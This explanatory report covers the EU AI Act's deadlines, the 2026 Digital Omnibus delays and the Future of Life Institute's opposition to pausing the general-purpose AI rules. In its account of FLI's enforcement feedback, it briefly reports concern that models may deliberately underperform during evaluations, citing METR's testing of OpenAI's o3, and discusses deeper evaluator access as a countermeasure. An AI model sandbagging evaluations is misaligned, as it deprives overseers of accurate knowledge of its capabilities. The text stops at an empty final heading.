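# The Future of Life Institute's opposition to delaying the EU AI Act through the Digital Omnibus

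## The AI Act's deadlines and how the Digital Omnibus changed them

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from artificial intelligence, argued that the European Union should apply its rules for general-purpose AI models on time, opposing companies that wanted a pause. In 2026 the EU amended its AI Act through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI but did not change the dates of the rules for general-purpose models.

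### Rules for uses and rules for models

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it regulates AI systems according to what people do with them. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, describes four levels of risk on its *AI Act* page. A few practices, such as social scoring, are illegal. High-risk uses are legal if they meet certain conditions. The Commission's examples include software for sorting job applications, marking exams or scoring people's credit, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. Some lower-risk systems have only transparency duties (a chatbot has to tell people that they are not talking to a human), and most have none.

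High-risk systems fall into two groups with separate deadlines. The first covers systems used in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, among them hiring, education, credit and biometrics. The second covers AI in products regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, mainly when the AI is a safety component of a product that needs an outside assessment. Providers in both groups must meet requirements on data governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight and robustness. The Act states these requirements in general terms, and the technical detail should come from harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply.

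A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Because a model's developer cannot foresee every use, the Act attaches some duties to the model itself. If a firm builds a recruitment tool on another company's model, the tool is high-risk because of what it does, and the firm must follow the high-risk rules. The model's developer must follow the GPAI rules, whether or not anyone uses the model for hiring. The two sets of rules are in different chapters of the Act and have different starting dates, so legislators could change one set's dates without changing the other's.

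### The obligations for general-purpose models

Article 53 of the Act gives every GPAI provider four main duties:

- keep technical documentation of the model, which the authorities can ask to see;
- give developers who build on the model the information they need to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

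Article 55, the part of the Act closest to FLI's own concerns, adds duties for providers of the most capable models, those with what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The provider must evaluate the model (including by adversarial testing), assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of these large-scale risks, including cyberattacks, the manipulation of people, AI that escapes human control, damage to fundamental rights, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incidents.

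The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises GPAI providers. On 10 July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice to help them comply, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Providers that sign the Code can rely on it to show that they meet their obligations, and those that don't sign must show this by other means. The Code has less legal weight than a harmonised standard because following it creates no presumption of conformity.

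### Why duties and enforcement began a year apart

The GPAI duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. This is because Article 113 makes 2 August 2026 the Act's default start date, with some exceptions. One exception is the chapter on GPAI models, which started a year earlier. The provisions for investigating and fining providers of these models kept the default date, as Technology's Legal Edge pointed out in *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025) when the duties began.

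During that year, a provider that ignored its duties was breaking the law, but the AI Office could not fine it. The European Commission writes in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that the Office received information from providers and held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with them about how they handled systemic risk. Since August 2026, the Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require measures against a risk, and restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market.

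It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Providers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have a later deadline to comply, generally 2 August 2027, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

When the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, the GPAI duties had applied for more than three months, but their enforcement had not yet begun. The main high-risk requirements were still at least eight months away.

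### The Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025

In its proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the European Commission argued for delay because the harmonised standards for high-risk systems were late and member states had been slow to designate the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act requires. Companies would therefore have had to comply without the tools meant to help them do so.

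The Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to a decision, which it would adopt, confirming that adequate standards, specifications or guidelines were available. The rules would apply six months after that decision for the areas listed in Annex III and twelve months after it for products under Annex I. If no decision came, they would apply anyway on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, so the longest possible delay was sixteen months for listed uses and twelve for products. Both were shorter than the two-year "stop the clock" that some companies had asked for.

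Four other changes matter here:

- **Marking of AI-generated content.** From 2 August 2026 the Act requires generative AI systems to put machine-readable marks on their output. Systems already on the market by then would get six more months, until 2 February 2027.
- **AI literacy.** The Act obliged companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The proposal replaced this with a duty on the Commission and member states to encourage such training.
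- **Registration.** A provider may conclude that its system, although used in a sensitive area, performs too narrow a task to be high-risk. It would no longer have to enter that system in the EU database, though it would still have to document its reasoning.
- **Supervision.** The AI Office would become the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model, and of AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission estimated that its new tasks under the proposal would need 53 full-time staff, 15 of them by redeployment.

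The Commission prepared no impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical. Niestadt (2026) noted in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, that not all stakeholders agreed. The briefing also breaks down the expected savings, which the Commission put at up to €429.5 million a year. The literacy change accounts for €222.75 million, the new high-risk timetable for between €68 million and €204 million, and easier terms for mid-sized firms for another €2.5 million. At their upper ends, these three items make up almost the whole sum, so relief for GPAI providers was at most a very small part of the economic case.

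The proposal did not postpone the GPAI obligations. Its amendments to Article 113 concern the high-risk requirements and a group of articles that adapt other EU laws. It does not amend Articles 53 or 55, and its explanatory memorandum describes the GPAI obligations as "already applicable".

The Omnibus did affect GPAI models or their developers in three ways. One provision let providers of any AI model process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, subject to safeguards. Another removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU, a power that might have brought the voluntary Code closer to law. A third widened the AI Office's supervision, putting chatbots and other products under the same authority as the models they are built on. The extra time for marking content also helped companies that develop GPAI models, because it covered what the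 text calls "general-purpose AI systems". But the marking duty applies to the finished system, and the duties on the model did not change.

### From proposal to law

Legislation like the Digital Omnibus needs the agreement of both the Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. The governments' ambassadors adopted the Council's negotiating position on 13 March 2026, and Agence Europe's *EU27 approve negotiating mandate for revision of AI Act* described the text as a brake on the Commission's ambitions. Two parliamentary committees adopted a joint position on 18 March, and the full Parliament endorsed its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions.

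Both institutions had rejected the floating deadline and wanted fixed dates for the high-risk rules, as Inside Privacy's *MEPs Adopt Joint Position on Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported before the plenary vote. The EU's data protection authorities had also objected in January to the literacy change and to ending registration. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) found that the Council's position reflected some of their concerns.

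Talks in late April failed over Annex I, which concerns how the Act should treat products that already have their own safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The original high-risk deadline of 2 August would take effect unless the amendment became law first. The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament gave final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). Abstentions had risen more than sevenfold since March. The Council approved the deal on 29 June. The Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

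The table gives the dates at each stage. Those in the last column come from the adopted regulation, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), and from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Rules | Original date | Commission's proposal | Final date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI obligations, models new to the market from 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 | No change | 2 August 2025 |
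| GPAI obligations, models already on the market before then | 2 August 2027 | No change | 2 August 2027 |
| Commission's power to enforce the GPAI obligations | 2 August 2026 | No change | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed areas (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | Six months after a decision that support tools are ready; 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after such a decision; 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
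| Marking of AI-generated content, new systems | 2 August 2026 | No change | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | None | 2 December 2026 |

For high-risk systems, the legislators adopted the longest delay that the Commission's proposal allowed. Under the proposal, a decision in early 2027 could have made the rules for listed uses apply that summer. The legislators instead set fixed dates, which gave companies certainty but ruled out that earlier start.

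The delay also has a lasting effect, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the rules apply. These systems become subject to the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Under the adopted text, selling one unit before the deadline also exempts later units of the same type and model. A hiring tool launched in the autumn of 2027 can therefore remain exempt as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

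On other points, Parliament and the Council moved the proposal back towards the original Act. Companies keep their own AI literacy duty in a weaker form. They must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level. The registration requirement remains, with less information to file. Parliament and the Council also cut the extra time for marking content from six months to four. By contrast, they moved machinery almost entirely out of the AI Act and into its own safety law, to which the Commission must add matching AI requirements by 2 August 2028.

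The legislators gave the AI Office a stronger role than the Commission had proposed. The Commission had intended to define the Office's powers over AI systems later, in an implementing act, but the legislators wrote them into the regulation, including powers to inspect business premises, make a company's commitments binding and impose daily penalties. They also kept some areas under national authorities, including critical infrastructure, law enforcement and the administration of justice, and required that the Office receive adequate resources.

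The adopted text does not change the obligations for GPAI models or their dates. The duties still apply from 2 August 2025 under Article 113, which was not amended on this point, and the deadline for older models is still in 2027. The Commission's power to enforce the duties began on 2 August 2026, as the original Act provided.

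## What the Future of Life Institute has said in print

FLI began asking for rules on general-purpose AI (GPAI) in 2021. Risto Uuk, its head of European policy and research, has written or co-written its main texts on those rules since 2023. Uuk's *EU AI Act Newsletter* lists FLI's two priorities in Europe as the beneficial development of AI and the regulation of lethal autonomous weapons. In July 2025 Uuk argued in print against postponing the GPAI rules. FLI appears to have published no position on the Omnibus itself.

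### Early papers, 2021 to 2023

The Commission's first draft of the Act, from April 2021, regulated AI by its use and set no separate duties for models that could serve thousands of uses. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) is dated 4 August. Uuk (2026) recalls in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that FLI and others warned in that month's public consultation, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, that the draft did not address general-purpose AI.

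In another paper, the Future of Life Institute (2022) called for obligations before and after general-purpose systems reach the market. It argued that European companies would build these mainly American systems into their products without being able to understand the full risks. Researchers had found an anti-Muslim bias in one such system, and small firms might discover such faults only when they experimented with it.

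By July 2023 the Council and the Parliament had each taken a position that put some duties on the providers of these systems, and they were negotiating the final text. Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, set out what FLI wanted from the talks. Mark Brakel was Uuk's colleague at FLI. Their main requests were to:

- apply the duties to all general-purpose systems, so that developers would have no reason to keep a system away from European firms in order to avoid extra rules;
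- have an outside body assess whether providers comply, instead of relying on their internal controls;
- make providers check who their customers are and how they use the system, as banks do;
- stop providers from escaping their duties by declaring that nobody should put their system to a high-risk use;
- create a new EU agency, an AI Office, to coordinate enforcement.

Brakel and Uuk were already concerned about timing. They wanted the GPAI rules in the law itself, because leaving them to implementing acts, which the Commission adopts later, would delay them beyond the Act's two-year transition period. They also argued that regulation would not hold Europe back, because computing power, data and talent would decide its place in AI, and that strict rules could even help. Their example was commercial aviation, where the risk of death fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008 while passenger traffic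 grew by 5% a year. The figures are evidence that a heavily regulated industry can grow, but not that regulation caused the growth.

FLI got part of what it asked for. The Act puts duties directly on GPAI providers, and there is an AI Office, although it is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. FLI did less well on outside assessment, since Article 55 has the providers of the most capable models evaluate those models themselves. The argument over outside testing then moved to the Code of Practice.

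### Safeguards and red tape

Independent experts drafted the Code with the AI Office, and FLI was one of nearly a thousand stakeholders that took part. In its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), FLI also welcomed the Commission's plan for a panel of independent experts under the Act and asked for a stronger version.

The experts had planned to release the third draft of the Code on 17 February 2025, but it was late. In PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Push Back at a Crucial Time*, Uuk said he believed pressure from the technology industry had caused the delay. The article includes no evidence for this. He added that the rules on systemic risk were a particular difficulty and that they applied to 10 to 15 of the biggest models.

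On 20 May, with the Code still unfinished, Uuk and Tamkivi replied in *Fortune* to large technology companies and trade associations that wanted lighter AI rules for the sake of innovation (*The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards*, 2025). Sten Tamkivi, who does not work for FLI, is a partner at the European venture fund Plural and was an early executive at Skype, so he could speak about start-ups from experience.

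Uuk and Tamkivi, both Estonians, agreed that Europe has too much bureaucracy, but they saw the problem in the rules for starting and expanding a company. Founding a company in Estonia takes ten minutes online and costs about €200. In Belgium it costs over €1,000 in notary fees and can take weeks, and in Greece or Italy it can take months. A company that expands across a border faces new national requirements for hiring, raising capital and serving customers. Uuk and Tamkivi wanted the EU to remove these obstacles and called the general drive to cut regulation "laudable".

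The authors argued that the AI safety rules were a separate matter because they apply to only about ten companies worldwide, which are among the richest in history. Much of the article defends independent testing of the most capable models under certain conditions. The authors argued that the companies had accepted the idea in earlier voluntary commitments and could easily afford it. They cited a survey in which between 62% and 87% of experts agreed that outside assessment helps reduce systemic risks, and nearly all thought it technically feasible. FLI researchers helped run that survey, so it is not independent support for FLI's view.

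The article discusses the content of the rules but not their dates. It also does not consider start-ups that make hiring software or medical devices. The high-risk rules apply to such firms, and the point about ten rich companies does not apply to them.

### The case against a pause, July 2025

The fullest argument against delay is *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready* (Caroli and Uuk, 2025), published in Tech Policy Press on 10 July 2025. It answers two open letters from European companies and investors, one of which asked for a two-year pause of both the GPAI and the high-risk rules. Laura Caroli, an AI policy specialist, was not at FLI. The article appeared just over three weeks before the GPAI duties were to apply and a few hours before the Commission published the Code.

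One of the letters had objected that companies cannot comply with rules that do not yet exist in workable form. Caroli and Uuk replied that the duties are in Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, and that these articles, not the voluntary Code, would take effect in August. They added that the Code was ready anyway, because the participants had seen an overview of the final text on 3 July.

The first part of this reply would also apply to the high-risk rules, which are in the Act too and supported by voluntary standards, but the second part would not, because the high-risk standards were late.

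The authors next argued that companies had known the August date since at least June 2024. The Act is dated 13 June 2024 and appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July, but the difference does not affect the argument. The same argument applies equally to the high-risk rules, because the Act also set their original dates.

According to the article, the high-risk rules cover a much wider range of businesses than the strictest GPAI duties, which fall on the handful of companies whose models pose systemic risk. The article also claims that many of these companies were already doing much of what the Act requires. They had made voluntary safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit and published safety frameworks before the Paris summit in early 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, had acknowledged that the Code largely matches the industry's best practices.

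Caroli and Uuk conceded that the companies' frameworks were weaker on transparency and copyright. They thought any provider could meet the duties in those areas, but that the will to do so was missing. The claim about existing practice therefore supports the safety duties in Article 55 better than it supports the general duties in Article 53.

The article also suggested that the rules would be undemanding at first. Companies that signed the Code would have time to put it into practice, and the AI Office would talk to the others before investigating them. Fines would become possible only a year later. This argument does not apply to the high-risk rules either, because the Act gave them no comparable year without enforcement.

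The authors also wrote that a delay would "undermine legal certainty, deter investment and innovation, and penalize early movers", by which they meant companies that had prepared in good faith before the deadline. The reasoning applies to both sets of rules, since a maker of hiring software that has already paid for compliance also loses out if its competitors get more time. But the article makes this point in a single sentence, without evidence.

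Finally, they wrote that surveys indicated large majorities in France, Germany and Spain wanted the Commission to implement the Act as planned. That would count against any postponement, including one for high-risk systems, although general support for the timetable is weak evidence of how people would weigh a particular deadline against the lack of standards.

The article discloses that FLI was among the stakeholders that participated in the Code. FLI's representative and Caroli complained that the organisers had held workshops for model providers alone, with nothing equivalent for civil society groups, and that the final text was substantially weaker than earlier versions. FLI's representative was thus defending the rules' start date even though he thought industry had already weakened the practical guide to them. He and Caroli wrote that some of the industry's messaging had entered "the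 realm of propaganda". They noted that Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral AI, had signed the letter asking for a pause three months after stating publicly that regulation was not Europe's problem.

The article's central argument was that the GPAI rules were ready. Caroli and Uuk also urged the Commission to resist the companies' "delay tactics", and the pause the companies wanted included the high-risk rules. But the two did not separately defend the high-risk deadlines, and they accepted that the Commission would go on to simplify the Act. Their position also predates the Omnibus proposal by four months, so it cannot be FLI's reply to that proposal.

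### During the Omnibus negotiations

FLI seems to have issued no statement dedicated to the Omnibus between November 2025 and July 2026, while the EU debated and adopted it. Uuk and Brakel do not appear to have criticised it in the press either. FLI may have shared its views privately or in comments to the Commission. It may have stayed silent in public because the proposal did not change the GPAI dates, but it has not said so.

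Amnesty International and eight other organisations called on the Parliament and the Council to reject the deal of 7 May, but FLI is not among the groups named in Amnesty International's *EU*. Tech Policy Press reported in April that Caroli had criticised one detail of the negotiations. The Council wanted the ban on "nudifier" apps to start later, which she said would leave "almost one year of harm". Although she had earlier written an article with Uuk, she was speaking for herself and not for FLI.

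FLI's newsletter followed the Omnibus closely, but as news. On 17 November 2025, two days before the proposal, Uuk told subscribers to expect a year-long delay to key elements of the Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* reported the Parliament's position and summarised Amnesty's view that the Omnibus was an unprecedented rollback of digital protections. It also included more favourable comments from the AI Standards Lab, which welcomed the proposed powers for the AI Office. The issue attributed these opinions to their sources without adding its own.

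On 20 May 2026, The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026) reported the final deal through the Commission's statement welcoming it. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* noted one of the deal's lesser-known effects, a one-year extension, to August 2027, of the deadline for setting up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under official supervision. Including these items in the newsletter does not imply that the institute endorses the opinions in them.

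FLI's publications under its own name in these months concerned enforcement of the GPAI rules. In March 2026 the Commission released a draft implementing regulation on how it would evaluate models and conduct proceedings against their providers. FLI responded on 10 April with Uuk's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), which supported much of the draft and made seven recommendations.

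Uuk particularly welcomed the Commission's access to a model's weights, the numerical values that determine its behaviour, and to the infrastructure that runs it. Testers who can only send a model questions may not notice when it deliberately underperforms. He cited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which had acknowledged that it could not rule this out when it tested OpenAI's o3. He also supported a power to make providers switch off any logging that would let them track the Commission's tests.

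The longest recommendation is about the independence of the experts the Commission appoints to evaluate models. Uuk proposed that they have no current ties to any GPAI provider, including research funding and advisory roles, that they publish their interests from the past three years, and that they not take a job with a provider for 12 months after an appointment. Past ties should not exclude anyone until 2 August 2028, because there are still few qualified evaluators and many of them work in the industry. After that date, a conflict of interest with any provider in the previous 12 months would disqualify an expert.

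FLI accepted a transition period here on the ground that the necessary people were not yet available. The industry makes a similar argument for more time, but FLI's concession covers only who may carry out evaluations. It would not have postponed any provider's duties or the Commission's power to enforce them.

The other six recommendations were to:

- let the Commission order interim measures against models already on the market, and at any stage of a case;
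- keep confidential the identity of companies that complain about a provider, since they often depend on its model and could face retaliation;
- set out the grounds, procedure and maximum amounts for periodic penalty payments, which put continuing pressure on a company that does not comply;
- publish summaries of the findings, and allow civil society groups and researchers to submit evidence;
- allow enough time for evaluations, especially of models with systemic risk;
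- give evaluators access to a model both with its safeguards and before the developer has added them.

The paper does not discuss the Omnibus, although the Parliament and the Council were then negotiating it. Uuk treated the enforcement date as settled and focused on what the Commission should be able to do from that date.

Uuk took the same approach in his Tech Policy Press article of 20 July 2026, a week before the Omnibus entered into force. He was replying to critics who said ChatGPT had shown the Act to be obsolete before it became law. He argued that the legislators had adapted. The Slovenian presidency of the Council raised the question of general-purpose AI in November 2021, the French presidency developed it in 2022, and the final negotiations of December 2023 produced the current rules for general-purpose AI.

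Uuk praised the Code of Practice as a way to update expectations "without reopening the law". His article doesn't mention the Omnibus, which was about to reopen the law. He wrote that the real test would come once enforcement began in August. He called it reasonable to ask whether a voluntary code can be relied on so heavily, and wrote that success would depend on institutional capacity and the political will to enforce difficult decisions.

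### After the Omnibus became law

On 19 November 2026, exactly a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, FLI commented on another draft implementing regulation. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, by Uuk and Eliška Andrš, an FLI policy researcher, is about AI systems, not GPAI models. The draft regulation sets out procedures required by Articles 75c and 75d of the Act. Neither article was in the Act as adopted in 2024, and the Omnibus was the law that added the AI Office's powers over AI systems to the Act.

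Uuk and Andrš broadly supported the draft's limitation periods and its safeguards for access to the case file. They asked for equal treatment of the parties on time limits and better protection for third parties who give the Commission information. Uuk had asked in April for similar protection for companies that complain about a model provider. They did not ask the EU to undo the Omnibus, and by then FLI was helping to shape how the AI Office would use powers the Omnibus had given it.

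## The companies that asked for a pause and the groups that opposed one

In their July 2025 article, Caroli and Uuk responded to two open letters published within a week of each other. Until the Omnibus became law, other companies and trade associations kept asking for delays, though several wanted to postpone only the high-risk rules. Rights and consumer groups opposed the delays, mostly to defend rules that FLI rarely wrote about.

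### The letters of summer 2025

In June 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called on the EU to freeze its plans for enforcing the Act. Johannes Schildt, the founder of the Swedish health company Kry, then drafted an open letter making the same request. Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025) published the letter on 30 June and reported that close to 30 founders and investors supported it, including Anton Osika of the software company Lovable, Steffen Tjerrild of the video company Synthesia and the investor Harry Stebbings. According to MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025), the supporters wanted a pause until the law was clear and pointed to the late Code of Practice.

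The supporters worried mainly about cost and fragmentation. Julia Elf, who co-founded Schildt's next company, told Sifted that the rules would concentrate the market because large firms could afford lawyers and compliance staff but start-ups might not. The news site DIGIT quoted the letter's warning that an unfinished Code would drive AI innovation out of Europe, and Synthesia's Alexandru Voica said that each member state would end up enforcing different rules.

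Both worries apply more to the high-risk rules than to the GPAI rules. National authorities enforce most of the high-risk rules, whereas the AI Office alone supervises GPAI providers. A start-up that only builds on another company's model has no GPAI duties. Article 53 entitles it to information from the model's developer, and a pause would have postponed that right too.

The second letter, which appeared on 3 July, was more specific. It came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of European companies led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst, and asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on the high-risk and GPAI rules. The letter launched with 46 chief executives as signatories, according to Techzine's *46 European CEOs want two-year pause for EU AI Act*, and the list later grew to 58 names. All the signatories represent companies or business associations, so FLI is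 not among them. SAP and Spotify belonged to the initiative but did not sign, according to The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025).

Few of the signatories develop large AI models. Mistral and Black Forest Labs do, but Airbus, Carrefour, Lufthansa and the sugar producer Südzucker are mainly users of AI. For most of them, the high-risk rules probably mattered more directly than the GPAI rules.

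The chief executives said the two years would give companies time to prepare and the EU time to simplify the rules. Finished guidance would satisfy a company that needs time to prepare but not one that wants different rules. Nils Rauer, a lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), thought the signatories were concerned with legal certainty and did not question the need for regulation. That fits the request for time to prepare, but the signatories also said they had detailed proposals for simplifying the rules on both GPAI models and high-risk systems.

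The chief executives' complaint about the Code was accurate when they made it. King & Spalding's *No 'Stop the Clock' For the EU AI Act* (2025) pointed out that the AI Office should have published the Code in early May but published it only on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began. However, the two-year delay the chief executives wanted was much longer than the Code's delay of about two months.

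### The Commission's refusals and Draghi's call

The Commission answered within a day. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists on 4 July, "There is no grace period. There is no pause." He said the August 2025 date for GPAI models and the August 2026 date for high-risk systems were legal deadlines (Foo, 2025, *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says*).

The Commission's position was less firm than this sounded. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reported that Regnier did not rule out the Code itself starting to operate only at the end of 2025. The responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had also said she would decide by the end of August whether to delay the high-risk rules, depending on whether the standards were ready.

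On 16 September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness, joined the calls for a pause. He wanted to halt only the high-risk stage, "until we better understand the drawbacks", as Kroet and Genovese quoted him in *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*, though several headlines suggested that he wanted to pause the whole Act. He did not say how long the pause should last. He was fairly positive about the rules already in force, saying that the bans had taken effect without major complications and that the codes of practice and the Commission's guidelines had "clarified responsibilities". Two months after the Code appeared, Draghi, one of the best-known critics of EU regulation, did not ask for a pause in the GPAI rules.

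The Commission refused again on 22 September, when Yvo Volman, one of its directors, told a parliamentary committee that there would be no "overall moratorium on the AI Act", as Kroet reported in *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*. The word "overall" allowed for a partial moratorium. Two months later the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, abandoning Regnier's statement for those systems but keeping to it for GPAI models. The proposal was closer to Draghi's request than to the chief executives', but this does not show that he caused it.

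### Companies that wanted different GPAI rules

Meta (2025) went further than either letter. In its 14 October submission to the Commission's consultation on the Omnibus, it asked the EU to pause the whole Act so that legislators could reform it, and to remove the GPAI rules, changes that guidance could not make.

Meta argued that the law should regulate what people do with AI, because harm arises in use. It said that rules for both the model and the products built on it would make companies do the same work twice. FLI had long disagreed, arguing that firms building on a model cannot see or repair its faults. Meta also objected that legislators had added the GPAI rules late, after the Commission's impact assessment, and without estimating their cost. Meta was right that the rules came late; FLI had complained that they were missing from the 2021 draft.

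Much of Meta's case concerned the threshold of 10^25 operations for systemic risk. Meta made two points about it:

- Developers cannot measure training compute exactly. They use different kinds of chips and numerical precision, sometimes they include other companies' models, and the AI Office's own guidelines allow a 30% margin of error.
- Compute is a poor guide to risk. Meta cited DeepSeek's R1, which it said could approach the reasoning performance of leading models at a fraction of the training cost.

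The measurement problem affects the outcome only for models near the threshold. The second point shows that a compute threshold can miss capable models, which supports adding other criteria at least as much as it supports dropping the duties. The Act already lets the Commission designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, also wanted to change the threshold. It had earlier called for a halt to the Act until all the missing elements were in place (Agence Europe, *AI Act, CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation*). In a statement on the day of the Commission's proposal, it welcomed the delay for high-risk systems but regretted that the Commission had not raised the "outdated compute threshold" (CCIA Europe, *Digital Omnibus*, 2025). It did not suggest a new figure.

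A higher threshold would have freed some models from the duties in Article 55 unless the Commission designated them individually. It would not have delayed anything, but it could have mattered more to FLI's main concern than any change to the high-risk dates. Neither the Commission nor the legislators took up the idea.

CCIA Europe seems to have given the request lower priority afterwards. It is not among the eight recommendations in its *Position Paper on the European Commission’s Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published in January. The association asked for fixed dates for high-risk systems and called 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 "appropriate". It also wanted a 12-month grace period for labelling AI-generated content, for both new systems and those already on the market.

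The legislators adopted those high-risk dates but shortened the grace period for labelling. After the deal of 7 May, CCIA Europe's *AI Omnibus* (2026) called the high-risk delay the "bare minimum" and complained that companies would have almost no time to prepare for labelling.

Another request for a pause came while the Parliament and the Council were negotiating. *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, a short paper in the German Bundestag's lobby register, calls for pausing the full Act, including the GPAI and transparency rules, until at least August 2028 to make room for a "competitiveness-driven review". The GPAI duties had already applied for more than half a year, so the pause would have suspended rules in force.

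The paper does not name its author, but it was probably Meta, though this is not confirmed. Its file number in the register matches 31 March 2026, the day Meta's German subsidiary updated two entries about EU digital law. One, Facebook Germany's *Änderungen des EU KI-Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Kohärenz mit bestehenden EU-Rechtsvorschriften* (2025), demands a pause in implementing the Act. The other, Facebook Germany's *Vereinfachung der Digitalgesetzgebung* (2025), concerns simplifying the Act through the Omnibus. The paper also repeats two requests from Meta's October submission, to pause the whole Act and to require regulators to promote innovation.

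### The argument from missing standards

The companies' best argument was that nobody can comply properly with rules whose technical details do not yet exist. DIGITALEUROPE, the European digital industry's trade association, applied this argument to the high-risk rules in *AI Act delay is not enough*, a statement of 16 February 2026. It called a delay urgent because the standards would not be ready and the enforcement structures were incomplete. It asked legislators to adopt the delay quickly and on its own, and to take more time over deeper reforms for makers of machinery and medical technology. The statement contains no request about GPAI models.

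In an undated joint letter, European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Help Europe Lead in AI*, small technology firms wrote that only 15 of the 45 technical standards had appeared and that nearly half would probably not be ready by August 2026. Only eight of the 27 member states had designated authorities to supervise the market, and only one had a working sandbox. The firms asked to delay the high-risk rules until at least August 2027, and in any case until six months after the standards, sandboxes and guidance were available.

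The case for a pause is strong for small makers of high-risk systems. Without a harmonised standard, they have to guess what the law requires or wait, while a large company can pay specialists to interpret it.

Companies also had no control over some of what was missing. Armangau reports in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* that Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council, which represents testing and certification firms, said assessment bodies could not be officially notified until the national authorities existed. A manufacturer whose product needs an outside assessment under the Act could therefore have had nobody to carry it out.

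GPAI providers, by contrast, had a single supervisor, a year without fines and, from 10 July 2025, a Code written for them. They had only three weeks to study the final Code, which might have justified some months of leniency, but once the Code was out, the argument no longer supported a two-year pause for GPAI models.

Opponents objected to a pause even for high-risk systems, saying that the companies asking for more time were mainly responsible for the late standards, since industry experts play a large part in writing them. The claim appears in a civil society letter of July 2025, which gives no evidence that the companies caused the delay. The consumer organisation BEUC repeated the claim in February 2026, citing that letter, which it had signed. Even if large companies did cause the delay, small firms that had no influence over the standards still need them.

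### The groups that opposed a pause

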